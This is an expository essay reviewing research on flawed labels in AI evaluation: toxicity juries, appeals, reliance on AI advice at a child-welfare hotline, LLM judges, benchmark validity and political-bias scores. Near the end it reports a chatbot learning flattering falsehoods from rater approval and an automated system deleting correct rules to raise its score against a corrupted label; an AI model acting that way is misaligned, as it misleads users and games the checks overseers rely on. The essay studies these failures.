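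In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) have the platform choose explicitly whose judgements count. Their system learns from 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4, and predicts how each of the thousands of annotators would rate a new comment. The platform describes the jury it wants, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four racial groups. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median result as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

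A standard model's predictions differed from individual people's ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding people's race, gender, politics and similar characteristics reduced this to 0.81, and adding each person's own rating history reduced it to 0.61. Group characteristics accounted for only about a third of the improvement, which fits Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs matter more than race.

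The researchers asked Discord and Reddit moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable designs, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times their share of the original dataset. The average error for the chosen jurors fell from 1.05 with the standard model to 0.62. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones on which annotators had disagreed more than usual.

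Choosing different people may not explain all of that 13.6%, because the comparison also changed the model. On comments with ten ratings, the jury system predicted the average rating more accurately than the standard model (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), even when the annotators were the same. Comparing two juries within the same system would separate the effect of the people from the effect of the model.

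The system predicts jurors' personal reactions to a comment, not what the written rule requires, and the jurors never see the comment or discuss it. A platform can also vary the jury by topic, for instance by giving women more seats for comments about women, but someone has to decide whom a comment concerns. The bus joke could concern politicians, bus passengers or people who have been attacked. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could choose racist jurors, deliberately or by accident, and might use juries to avoid taking a position on policy or to escape blame for its decisions.

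### What successful appeals reveal

Appeals offer some test of moderation decisions because someone looks at the case again. Users can usually appeal to the platform first. On Facebook and Instagram, some can then go to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act also lets users take disputes to certified out-of-court bodies. If many appeals succeed, moderation decisions are less firm than they look, but the success rate doesn't measure how many of all decisions were wrong.

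Suppose moderators remove 10,000 comments, users appeal 500 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 200 of those, or 40%. If all 9,500 removals that nobody appealed were right, only 2% of all removals were wrong. If one in ten of those 9,500 was wrong, the total rises to 1,150, or 11.5%. The appeal results are the same in both cases, so they can't show which error rate is correct.

People are more likely to appeal when they think they will win or when the post matters to them, and many don't appeal at all. The Oversight Board then takes a small number of cases that raise difficult or important questions, so its reversals are weak evidence about ordinary removals. Appeals against removals also don't include harmful comments that moderators left up.

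A reviewer may reverse a decision because the moderator misread the rule. The Oversight Board also considers human rights standards, so it may reverse a decision that followed the rule correctly. Sometimes the reviewer just has a different opinion. In their earlier paper, Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum where moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts. If an appeal there only meant asking another moderator, about 29% of appeals would succeed even if users chose at random which removals to challenge.

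A platform could estimate its error rate by having trained reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions, including comments left up, without seeing the original verdict. If they rechecked 400 removals and found about 12% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The recheck would show how often the platform misapplied the rule, assuming the reviewers read it correctly, but not whether the rule was good.

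### Many labels or one rule?

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that majority voting on labels discriminates against minorities. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation, published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading computing conferences. They contrast two Sanskrit terms for justice. *Niti* means following consistent procedures, while *nyaya* concerns what actually happens to people. They think the field has neglected *nyaya* in its pursuit of *niti*. Counting every vote equally is a consistent procedure, but it can let the majority outvote a small group every time the question is whether something is abuse aimed at that group.

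They also warn against treating agreement as proof of quality. Annotators who fear losing pay may guess what the client wants instead of giving their own view, so some agreement in a dataset may be compliance. Their remedies include keeping the full range of labels, recording annotators' reasons, and giving people with relevant experience more say over the result.

The review identifies themes in the literature but does not measure how often majority votes harm minorities. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which probably brought in many papers already critical of majority labels. It also attributes the 14% of outcomes that changed in the jury study to the jury's composition, although that study had changed the model as well.

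Dissent can reflect prejudice as well as valuable experience. In Sap and colleagues' study, people with the most racist beliefs were the least likely to see anti-Black posts as racist. Preserving every minority opinion would preserve theirs too, so a platform needs a reason to give some dissenters more weight. One good reason is knowledge, since people who speak a dialect are more likely to understand posts written in it. Another is that the people a comment attacks bear the harm, but this moral argument doesn't make them better judges of what the rule says.

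One argument for a single rule is that two people who post the same joke should get the same treatment and be able to find out beforehand whether it is allowed. They can't easily find out if the answer depends on a jury's predicted votes. A written rule also gives appeal bodies a standard for checking decisions, and it makes the platform responsible for what it forbids.

But writing a rule down doesn't ensure that people will apply it the same way. Gordon and colleagues' earlier paper cites a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Consistent decisions can also be unfair, as when moderators misread the same dialect word every time and so misjudge everyone who uses it.

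The two sides conflict less if a platform separates writing the rule from enforcing it. The rule's writers need to know that Black and white raters may react very differently to the same exchange, which majority labels would hide. Once the writers have chosen a rule, moderators can enforce it for everyone, using labels from trained people who understand the language in question. Communities that want different standards can have different rules, as Reddit's forums already do.

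Under this arrangement, a moderator looking at the bus comment would see a 30% chance that it breaks the rule. The policy team would see how much people disagree about whether such jokes should be allowed. The councillor and the campaigner could both trust the 30% estimate, even though neither accepts the rule as the right standard for removing comments.

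## Can people rely on AI appropriately when the labels that score them are wrong?

A moderator who leaves the bus comment up despite a model's score of 0.8 applies the platform's rule correctly. But researchers who scored her against her colleagues' hurried decisions would count this as under-reliance on good advice. Wrong labels can make a person's judgement look worse or better than it is.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases, and its advice matches the recorded label in 80 of them. A user overrides the advice 20 times, including 15 times when it matched the label. Suppose also that 12 of the labels are wrong. The table shows how she scores if all 12 are among her overrides, and if all 12 are among the cases where she followed advice that matched the label.

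| | By the records | Wrong labels among her overrides | Wrong labels among advice she followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI got right | 80 | 68 | 68 |
| Under-reliance | 15/80 = 19% | 3/68 = 4% | 15/68 = 22% |
| Over-reliance | 15/20 = 75% | 15/32 = 47% | 27/32 = 84% |
| Her right decisions | 70 | 82 | 58 |

She makes the same 100 decisions in every column. According to the records, she would have done better by always following the AI. If the wrong labels are among her overrides, her judgement raised the number of correct decisions from 68 to 82. If they are among the cases where she followed the AI, she did even worse than the records suggest.

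Random label errors distort the figures too. Suppose a perfect user follows the AI in the 80 cases it gets right and overrides it in the 20 it gets wrong. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, they mark 8 correct recommendations as wrong and 2 wrong ones as correct. She then appears to have followed 8 of 26 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 31%, when her true rate is zero.

### What experiments on reliance assume

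Guerdan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with a model's help. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the proxy label and the target outcome were the same, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions didn't affect outcomes. The other six each looked at one complication, and only one looked at errors in the label.

The assumption does no harm when people estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture, as they did in one of the experiments, because nobody disputes the count. It matters more when researchers apply the results to hiring or child protection. Guerdan and colleagues also found that no experiment had yet shown how to tell warranted scepticism about a flawed model from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is good.

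An experiment to distinguish warranted scepticism from algorithm aversion would need cases with known answers and a model trained on answers that researchers had corrupted in a known way. Users with warranted scepticism would override the model mostly where the corruption had misled it, while users with algorithm aversion would override it about as often in other cases.

Newer measures of reliance still depend on correct labels. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review by three views of appropriate reliance. Ten use the traditional view, which compares the AI's advice with the final decision. Ten use the "appropriateness" view, which also includes the person's first answer but counts only cases where either that answer or the AI's advice was right and the other was wrong. Two use the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. If a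 person first answers "no", the AI advises "yes", and the person sticks with "no", whether that counts as appropriate reliance depends on the label.

| View | If the label is "yes" | If the label is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Appropriateness | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Dominance | Detrimental self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

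Correcting a wrong label reverses the verdict on whether someone relied on the AI appropriately, under every view. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested these measures on tasks with fixed right answers, and that text from generative AI often has none. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices, who may not know enough to notice a wrong label.

AI advice can help people much less when the AI's confidence is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with fixed answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when it was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but by only 2 points when it was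 confident and wrong or unconfident and right.

The study called the helpful confidence "calibrated", but on these puzzles it was high only when the answer was right. A calibrated model is still wrong in some of the cases where it is confident. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the results. Still, people followed confident advice even when it was wrong. A model calibrated to faulty labels will sometimes give confident wrong advice too, and its developer won't see the mistake in the test results.

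### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best evidence on how people use a model with a doubtful label comes from the Allegheny County child abuse hotline, the setting of the oracle test. When a teacher, relative or neighbour reports a concern, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. In August 2016 the county gave screeners and supervisors the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a risk score from 1 to 20.

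*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the tool in use until November 2018. It contained two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could override this.

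For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors to find out how they used the score. Staff described their job as making sure that children were safe in the near term, whereas the tool predicted events over two years. Some thought the longer view could complement their own but weren't sure how to combine the two. Others thought it was the wrong basis for deciding whether to investigate.

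Staff also had information that the tool lacked. In one case, they thought a father's record had raised the score, but they knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no data about the visit, and staff decided to investigate.

Some overrides involved what staff called retaliation reports, in which separated parents repeatedly report each other during a dispute. Earlier reports raise the tool's score. If a screener recognises such a dispute and recommends no investigation, an angry parent may soon call again. The tool will then have correctly predicted another report, and the screener's decision will look like under-reliance in the records, even if the child was never in danger.

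An override may also have nothing to do with the tool's accuracy. One supervisor decided not to investigate a case that scored 13, partly to avoid overburdening the caseworkers who visit families. She could have believed the score and still made that decision.

Staff who follow a score don't necessarily trust it. Managers reviewed how often staff overrode mandatory investigations, and some staff believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." Some therefore followed scores they disagreed with. In a log of their decisions, this would look like reliance on the tool, even though they were partly responding to their managers.

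### Did hotline staff correct the tool's mistakes?

After the launch, a technical fault sometimes made the tool read zeros in place of a family's actual records, so staff saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

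Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They showed a clear response to scores that were too high only at the top of the scale.

A score counted as wrong in this study if it differed from the one the tool would have produced with correct data. Staff could look up the correct data themselves. The result therefore shows that staff could often tell when the tool had malfunctioned, but not that they could tell when a properly calculated score misjudged the danger to a child.

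The study also has more direct evidence about danger. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the others. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the caseworkers who visited families didn't see the score, so they were unlikely to be just agreeing with it. But the figures leave out families that staff chose not to investigate, and a caseworker's decision to open a case is only a proxy for danger.

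Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and concluded that staff had reduced the tool's racial disparities. The county then sent corrected data, and the researchers repeated their analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The figures below come from that version and cover children in reports that staff could choose whether to investigate.

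| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The county never let the tool decide alone. The last row shows what would have happened if it had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. There would have been more investigations overall, which could explain some of the larger gap in percentage points. But the relative gap would also have been larger, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16% under staff decisions.

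The table supports two interpretations of how staff affected bias. Staff with the tool had a much smaller gap than the tool alone, so they may have corrected its bias. But their gap was almost the same as before the tool arrived, so the overrides may only have kept their decisions close to what they had been. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, even found that giving workers a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. These findings are compatible, because a tool can have a large gap and still correct some of its users' mistakes.

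A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions improved. Ignoring the score more often for Black children would have been a mistake if Black and white children with the same score were in equal danger, but a correction if poverty or past surveillance had raised Black children's scores. The researchers in the field experiment defined low risk by the score itself, so their evidence doesn't show which was true either.

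Comparing accuracy didn't settle the matter either. At first, the tool alone appeared to be right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear claim about which was more accurate. They also cautioned that the decision to investigate affects whether a child enters foster care, and that staff were being scored on the tool's outcomes, which they weren't trying to predict.

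The hotline evidence gives good reason to believe that some overrides were justified, because staff could explain them with facts the tool lacked. It doesn't show what share of all overrides were justified. To estimate that, someone would have to review random samples of overrides and of followed scores, using evidence about the children's safety.

### Measuring what reliance costs

Counting overrides also doesn't show how much they matter. If the AI and the user are equally likely to be right, following the AI too often costs nothing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure based on lost payoff. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's recommendation:

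$$\gamma = P(\text{final decision} = \text{AI's} \mid \text{AI's recommendation} \neq \text{person's own})$$

They then compare four scores:

- *R*₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own judgement, whichever is better.
- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two in each case.
- *Rₘ* is the best score possible for someone with this person's reliance level.
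- *B* is the score the person actually gets.

The difference between the person's score and the ideal has two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad\quad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose two screeners at a hotline, Maya and Tom, each handle 100 cases. Each agrees with the AI on 60 cases and is right about 50 of them. Each disagrees with the AI on the other 40, so either the AI or the screener is right. According to the records, the AI is right in 16 of the 20 disagreements over cases with long histories, 7 of the 10 over custody disputes, and 2 of the 10 over cases where the caller has new information. But repeated calls have distorted the labels for custody disputes, and the AI is actually right in only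 3 of those 10.

Maya follows the AI in the 20 cases with long histories and overrides it in the rest. Tom follows it in the same 20, and also in half of the custody disputes and half of the cases with new information. The table gives their average scores, with one point for each right decision.

| | Scored by the records | Scored by the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Better of always AI or always own judgement (*R*₀) | 75 | 71 |
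| Ideal decision-maker (*R*) | 81 | 81 |
| Maya's score | 77 | 81 |
| Maya's reliance loss | 67% | 0% |
| Maya's discrimination loss | 0% | 0% |
| Tom's score | 76 | 76 |
| Tom's reliance loss | 0% | 40% |
| Tom's discrimination loss | 83% | 10% |

Maya seems to trust the AI too little when she is scored against the records, but she is already making the best possible decisions. Tom's total is the same whether he is scored against the records or the truth, but the diagnosis changes. He seems to follow the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases when he is scored against the records, but his main fault is actually that he follows it too often.

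In this measure, a decision earns a point only if it matches the ground-truth label, so the label determines both the ideal reliance level and the person's score. Guo and colleagues explain their method with an example in which people predict whether defendants will be rearrested, so the ideal decision-maker is the best forecaster of arrests. If researchers had a better estimate of the target outcome, they could use it in place of the label without changing the mathematics.

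The measure is clearly useful when the answers are reliable. Guo and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which people answered law school entrance exam questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. This diagnosis is much safer than a similar one based on arrests because the exam has an answer key.

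### What users learn from biased feedback

People often learn how far to trust a system by finding out whether its advice was right. If that feedback comes from biased labels, they may learn to repeat the bias.

Suppose all 12 wrong labels were among the 20 cases in which the user overrode the AI. She was right in 17 of those cases, but feedback based on the records would count 15 of them as errors, so it would be sensible for her to stop overriding the AI. In the next 100 similar cases, her true accuracy would then fall from 82% to 68%, but her employer would probably consider the training a success because her recorded accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%.

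Telling users the model's accuracy has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues suggest giving people the AI's accuracy on held-out data if they misjudge how often it is right. Here the figure would be 80%, although the AI is right only 68% of the time. It would make a user who had correctly guessed 68% less accurate.

Allegheny staff received a different kind of feedback. The county told them little about how the tool worked, partly to prevent them from manipulating it, so they guessed a family's score before running the tool and then checked the result. This may have taught them to predict the score, but it couldn't show them whether the score was right about a child. Some who reported scores that seemed wrong got replies explaining why the tool was right. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, and that some had given up offering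 feedback.

New staff may be more vulnerable because they have never made decisions without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without the tool. This fits with people learning to rely on whatever they are trained with. But senior staff were also more likely than less experienced staff to investigate families with the same score and similar circumstances, and the study doesn't show which group protected children better. None of this evidence isolates the effect of biased feedback.

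### Showing users how the labels were made

One possible safeguard is to show users where the labels came from. Users who see that annotators worked carelessly may be slower to trust the model. But careful labelling could make them trust it too much if the labels measure the wrong thing. The hospital model that predicted costs took its labels from billing records, which could have looked flawless. A doctor deciding how far to trust it would have needed to know that the labels recorded spending rather than illness.

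## How can AI be evaluated on value-laden tasks?

A task is value-laden if deciding what counts as a good answer takes a value judgement. Examples include rating a chatbot's replies for helpfulness, harm, political balance or the quality of their moral advice. When a company asks people whether a reply is helpful, the label records only what those people thought of it, whereas a hospital's bills record something definite, even if it isn't what a doctor needs to know.

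There are no tests for moral advice, which is why it is usually contrasted with programming, where developers can run tests on code. People may argue about whether those tests cover enough, but not about whether the code passed. Even so, tests cover only part of what people want from code. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) note that tests can't verify most of what coding agents produce, including work that tidies or reorganises code. For that work, the record shows only whether a change was merged or abandoned, and engineers abandon some good changes because they duplicate other work.

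### One view, two opposite answers

Companies increasingly use a language model, called a judge, to rate other models' replies. To choose a judge, they usually ask several people to rate a sample of replies, treat the most common rating as correct, and pick the judge that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method can select the wrong judge, because raters often have to give one answer when they think more than one is reasonable.

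Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her dying father that she has left her husband, and it advises her to say nothing. Two raters, Priya and Dan, must answer yes or no to the question "Is this advice harmful?" Both think it is harmful if she will regret her silence and harmless if the news would only distress him, and the conversation doesn't show which is more likely. Priya answers yes because she prefers to flag doubtful replies, while Dan answers no because he says yes only in clear cases. Their answers are recorded as a disagreement even though they hold the same view. If the form had let them tick every reasonable answer, both would have ticked yes and no.

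Guerdan and colleagues call the ticked answers a response set. Their model separates what raters think from how they choose when forced. Let $\theta_{\text{yes}}$ be the share of raters who find only "yes" reasonable, $\theta_{\text{both}}$ the share who find both answers reasonable, and $\varphi$ the chance that someone who finds both reasonable says yes when forced. Then

$$\text{share who say yes} = \theta_{\text{yes}} + \varphi\,\theta_{\text{both}}, \qquad \text{share who find yes reasonable} = \theta_{\text{yes}} + \theta_{\text{both}}.$$

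When raters are forced to choose yes or no, their answers show only the share who chose each. Suppose 55 of 100 raters say yes. Perhaps 40 find only yes reasonable, 30 find only no reasonable, and the other 30 find both reasonable and split evenly. The result would be the same if 20 found only yes reasonable, 10 found only no reasonable, and 70 found both reasonable and split evenly. Yes is a reasonable answer to 70 raters in the first case and 90 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can't reveal the response sets, meaning the answers each rater finds reasonable, unless the form has an option for every possible view, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose when yes and no are both reasonable.

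The difference matters because organisations want to handle doubtful cases differently. In an invented example, raters agree that 20 of 100 replies are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless and 30 could reasonably be called either. When forced to pick one label, the raters call those 30 harmless. Judge A calls the 30 harmless both when forced to pick and when asked for every reasonable answer. Judge B calls them toxic when forced to pick, but gives both labels when asked for every reasonable answer. It also wrongly treats 5 of the clearly toxic replies as harmless.

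| How often the judge agrees with the raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | 100% | 65% |
| Removals on a children's site, which removes anything that could reasonably be called toxic | 70% | 95% |
| Removals on a debating forum, which removes only clear cases | 100% | 95% |

Anyone using the usual check would choose judge A for both sites, and judge A would leave up all 30 doubtful replies on the children's site. Judge B would work well on either site, as long as each site collects response sets from it and applies the site's own policy.

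### How much does the wrong check cost?

Guerdan and colleagues tested judges on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked each judge, ten times per item, both to choose a single answer and to select every answer it considered acceptable. The judges differed widely on doubtful items. On one task about the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a judge that answered "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges.

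The toxicity task used online comments. In a draft of the paper with eight judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched people's forced answers best, and Mistral Small came second to last. But when the judges had to decide which comments to filter out on the basis of response sets, Mistral Small came first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 30% worse. In the conference version, which has nine judges, Guerdan and colleagues report that the largest loss from the standard check was 31%.

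These figures depend on an assumption, because the datasets contained only forced answers. To construct the human response sets, the researchers assumed that a certain share of the people who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They tried different shares, based on the range they had seen among the judges. When the share was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole spread of answers, did nearly as well as response sets. The 31% therefore shows how badly the standard check can perform, but not how badly it usually performs. Finding that out would require asking people for their response sets. This need not be expensive, because in the experiments 100 items rated both ways were enough to recover most of the benefit.

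AI judges also contradict themselves. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges rated the same replies ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their own most common rating 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40 to 50%. The judges were fairly small models, now out of date, and were run at a setting that allows random variation. A judge that answers yes one time and no the next may look like one that finds both answers reasonable, but it may only be unstable. Asking it for a response set several times would help distinguish the two.

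### Turning a contested word into a count

Response sets show that raters find a question open, but not what the word in the question should mean. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that social scientists have been measuring contested concepts, such as democracy and ideology, for over fifty years. They recommend a framework from political science with four levels, which they illustrate with text that demeans social groups:

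1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition. Researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease.
3. The measurement instruments are the annotators, their guidelines and the rule for combining their answers, which here is to add up the occurrences.
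4. The measurements are the resulting counts.

This separates disputes about the definition from mistakes in applying it. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", and hiring more annotators to look for the listed patterns wouldn't answer that objection. But if a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total, developers can fix it without debating what "demeaning" means.

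Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to the instruments for measuring it, without first defining it precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, gave only broad definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

A written definition still involves value judgements. Even adding up the occurrences is one, because it gives comparing a group to a disease the same weight as calling its members inspirational. But a critic who can see the rule can change the weights and check whether the results change, which is much harder when crowdworkers apply an unwritten rule.

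### Do benchmarks for the same concept agree?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

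These counts also depend on labels assigned by people. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 53.4% may also be too high, since it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight with technical problems, and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge generally did. But the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative for benchmarks of refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias.

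Two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if both used a language model as a judge, whether or not they were meant to measure the same concept. When the researchers distinguished three scoring formats instead of two, a shared concept did predict similar rankings, but a shared format predicted them about twice as strongly.

BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, may partly measure reasoning. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

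Weak correlations don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. If two teams disagree about whether a model should refuse to explain how to pick a lock, their benchmarks should give different results, even if each measures its own team's standard well. But a buyer who sees a high "safety" score needs to know whose standard it reflects, and an average of the two scores would reflect neither.

### What is a political even-handedness score calibrated to?

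*Measuring political bias in Claude*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, tests whether models treat opposing political views equally well. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes requests from opposite sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Developers have since replaced all these models, but the method still shows what such a score can mean.

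The grader gives each pair of replies a probability of being even-handed, and Anthropic turns this into a yes or no with a cut-off of 0.5. A score of 94% means that Claude Sonnet 4.5, following Anthropic's instructions, rated 94% of the pairs as more likely even-handed than not. A model that got a probability of 0.55 for every pair would score 100%. The score reflects how Claude interprets Anthropic's definition of even-handedness. It doesn't show how many Democrats and Republicans would find the replies fair.

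As a check, Anthropic had other models grade some of the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs it compared, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Chance could account for much of the 92%, since two graders who each call 90% of pairs even-handed at random will agree 82% of the time. Models can also agree because they share a mistake, as the three that missed the same toxic comments did.

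The GPT-5 and Claude graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one of them said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. Claude failed such pairs because that reply hadn't done what the user asked. The disagreement seems to be about what even-handedness is, so adding another grader wouldn't resolve it.

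The definition can also conflict with accuracy. If the research on a question strongly favours one side, an honest pair of replies will contain stronger evidence for that side, and a strict grader could mark the pair down. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but this score doesn't measure accuracy.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists five kinds of bias, including asymmetric coverage, which means emphasising one legitimate view over others when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. If users requested an essay for each party and the model wrote a weak one and a brilliant one, the difference would not count as asymmetric coverage, but Anthropic's paired test would penalise it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any earlier OpenAI model in OpenAI's own tests. That is compatible with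 its fifth place in Anthropic's test, which compared it with rival models.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and has published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can try alternatives. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, so one alternative is to test this directly by asking people on each side.

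### Learning from approval

Labels do more damage when developers also use them for training. In a common method, raters (people or a judge model) compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply the raters will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give replies that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot learns to give replies that raters would approve of, which helps users only to the extent that the raters approve of the right things.

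As with yes-or-no predictions, careless mistakes in the labels matter less here than systematic ones. Suppose 100 similar questions each have one true but unwelcome answer and one false but flattering answer. If raters like flattery and choose the false answer to 60 of them, a chatbot that maximises approval will learn to give the false answer to all 100. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, so the real shift would be smaller, but still towards flattery.

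Even expert approval can be a poor guide to correctness. Shahidi and colleagues asked two teams of engineers to review 56 code changes without seeing the test results. Of the 36 changes that had failed hidden tests, one team identified only 3 as incorrect and the other only 4. The teams called failing changes correct 54% of the time and working changes correct about 53% of the time. Most of the failures in this sample were hard to see from the code, and the engineers spent only about five minutes on each change. Still, a model trained on those verdicts would learn nothing about whether code works. The hidden tests exposed the engineers' mistakes, but people who rate moral advice have no such tests to check their judgments against.

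A system that improves itself can also end up optimizing for agreement with bad labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system that rewrote a model's instructions for checking legal documents and kept the versions that scored best. It deleted correct compliance rules because doing so made the model agree with one corrupted label, which raised the score but made the instructions worse. This is a field report on one company's system, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

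When there is no fact to get right, it is less clear what it would mean for raters to err. It may mean approving of something they would reject on reflection. For example, a woman whose father is dying might at first like the advice to say nothing, then resent it a year later. A company could ask her again after a year, but training data usually records only the immediate reaction.

### Pooled preferences and pluralistic alignment

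Reward models usually give each reply a single score, *r*, and turn the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 60% of raters belong to a group that prefers blunt advice to gentle advice nine times out of ten, and the other 40% prefer gentle advice just as often. Blunt advice then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons will score blunt advice slightly higher, just as it would if every rater slightly preferred it. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward will be blunt with everyone, including the smaller group, which usually prefers gentle advice. If the company had recruited only 45% of its raters from the first group, the chatbot would be gentle with everyone.

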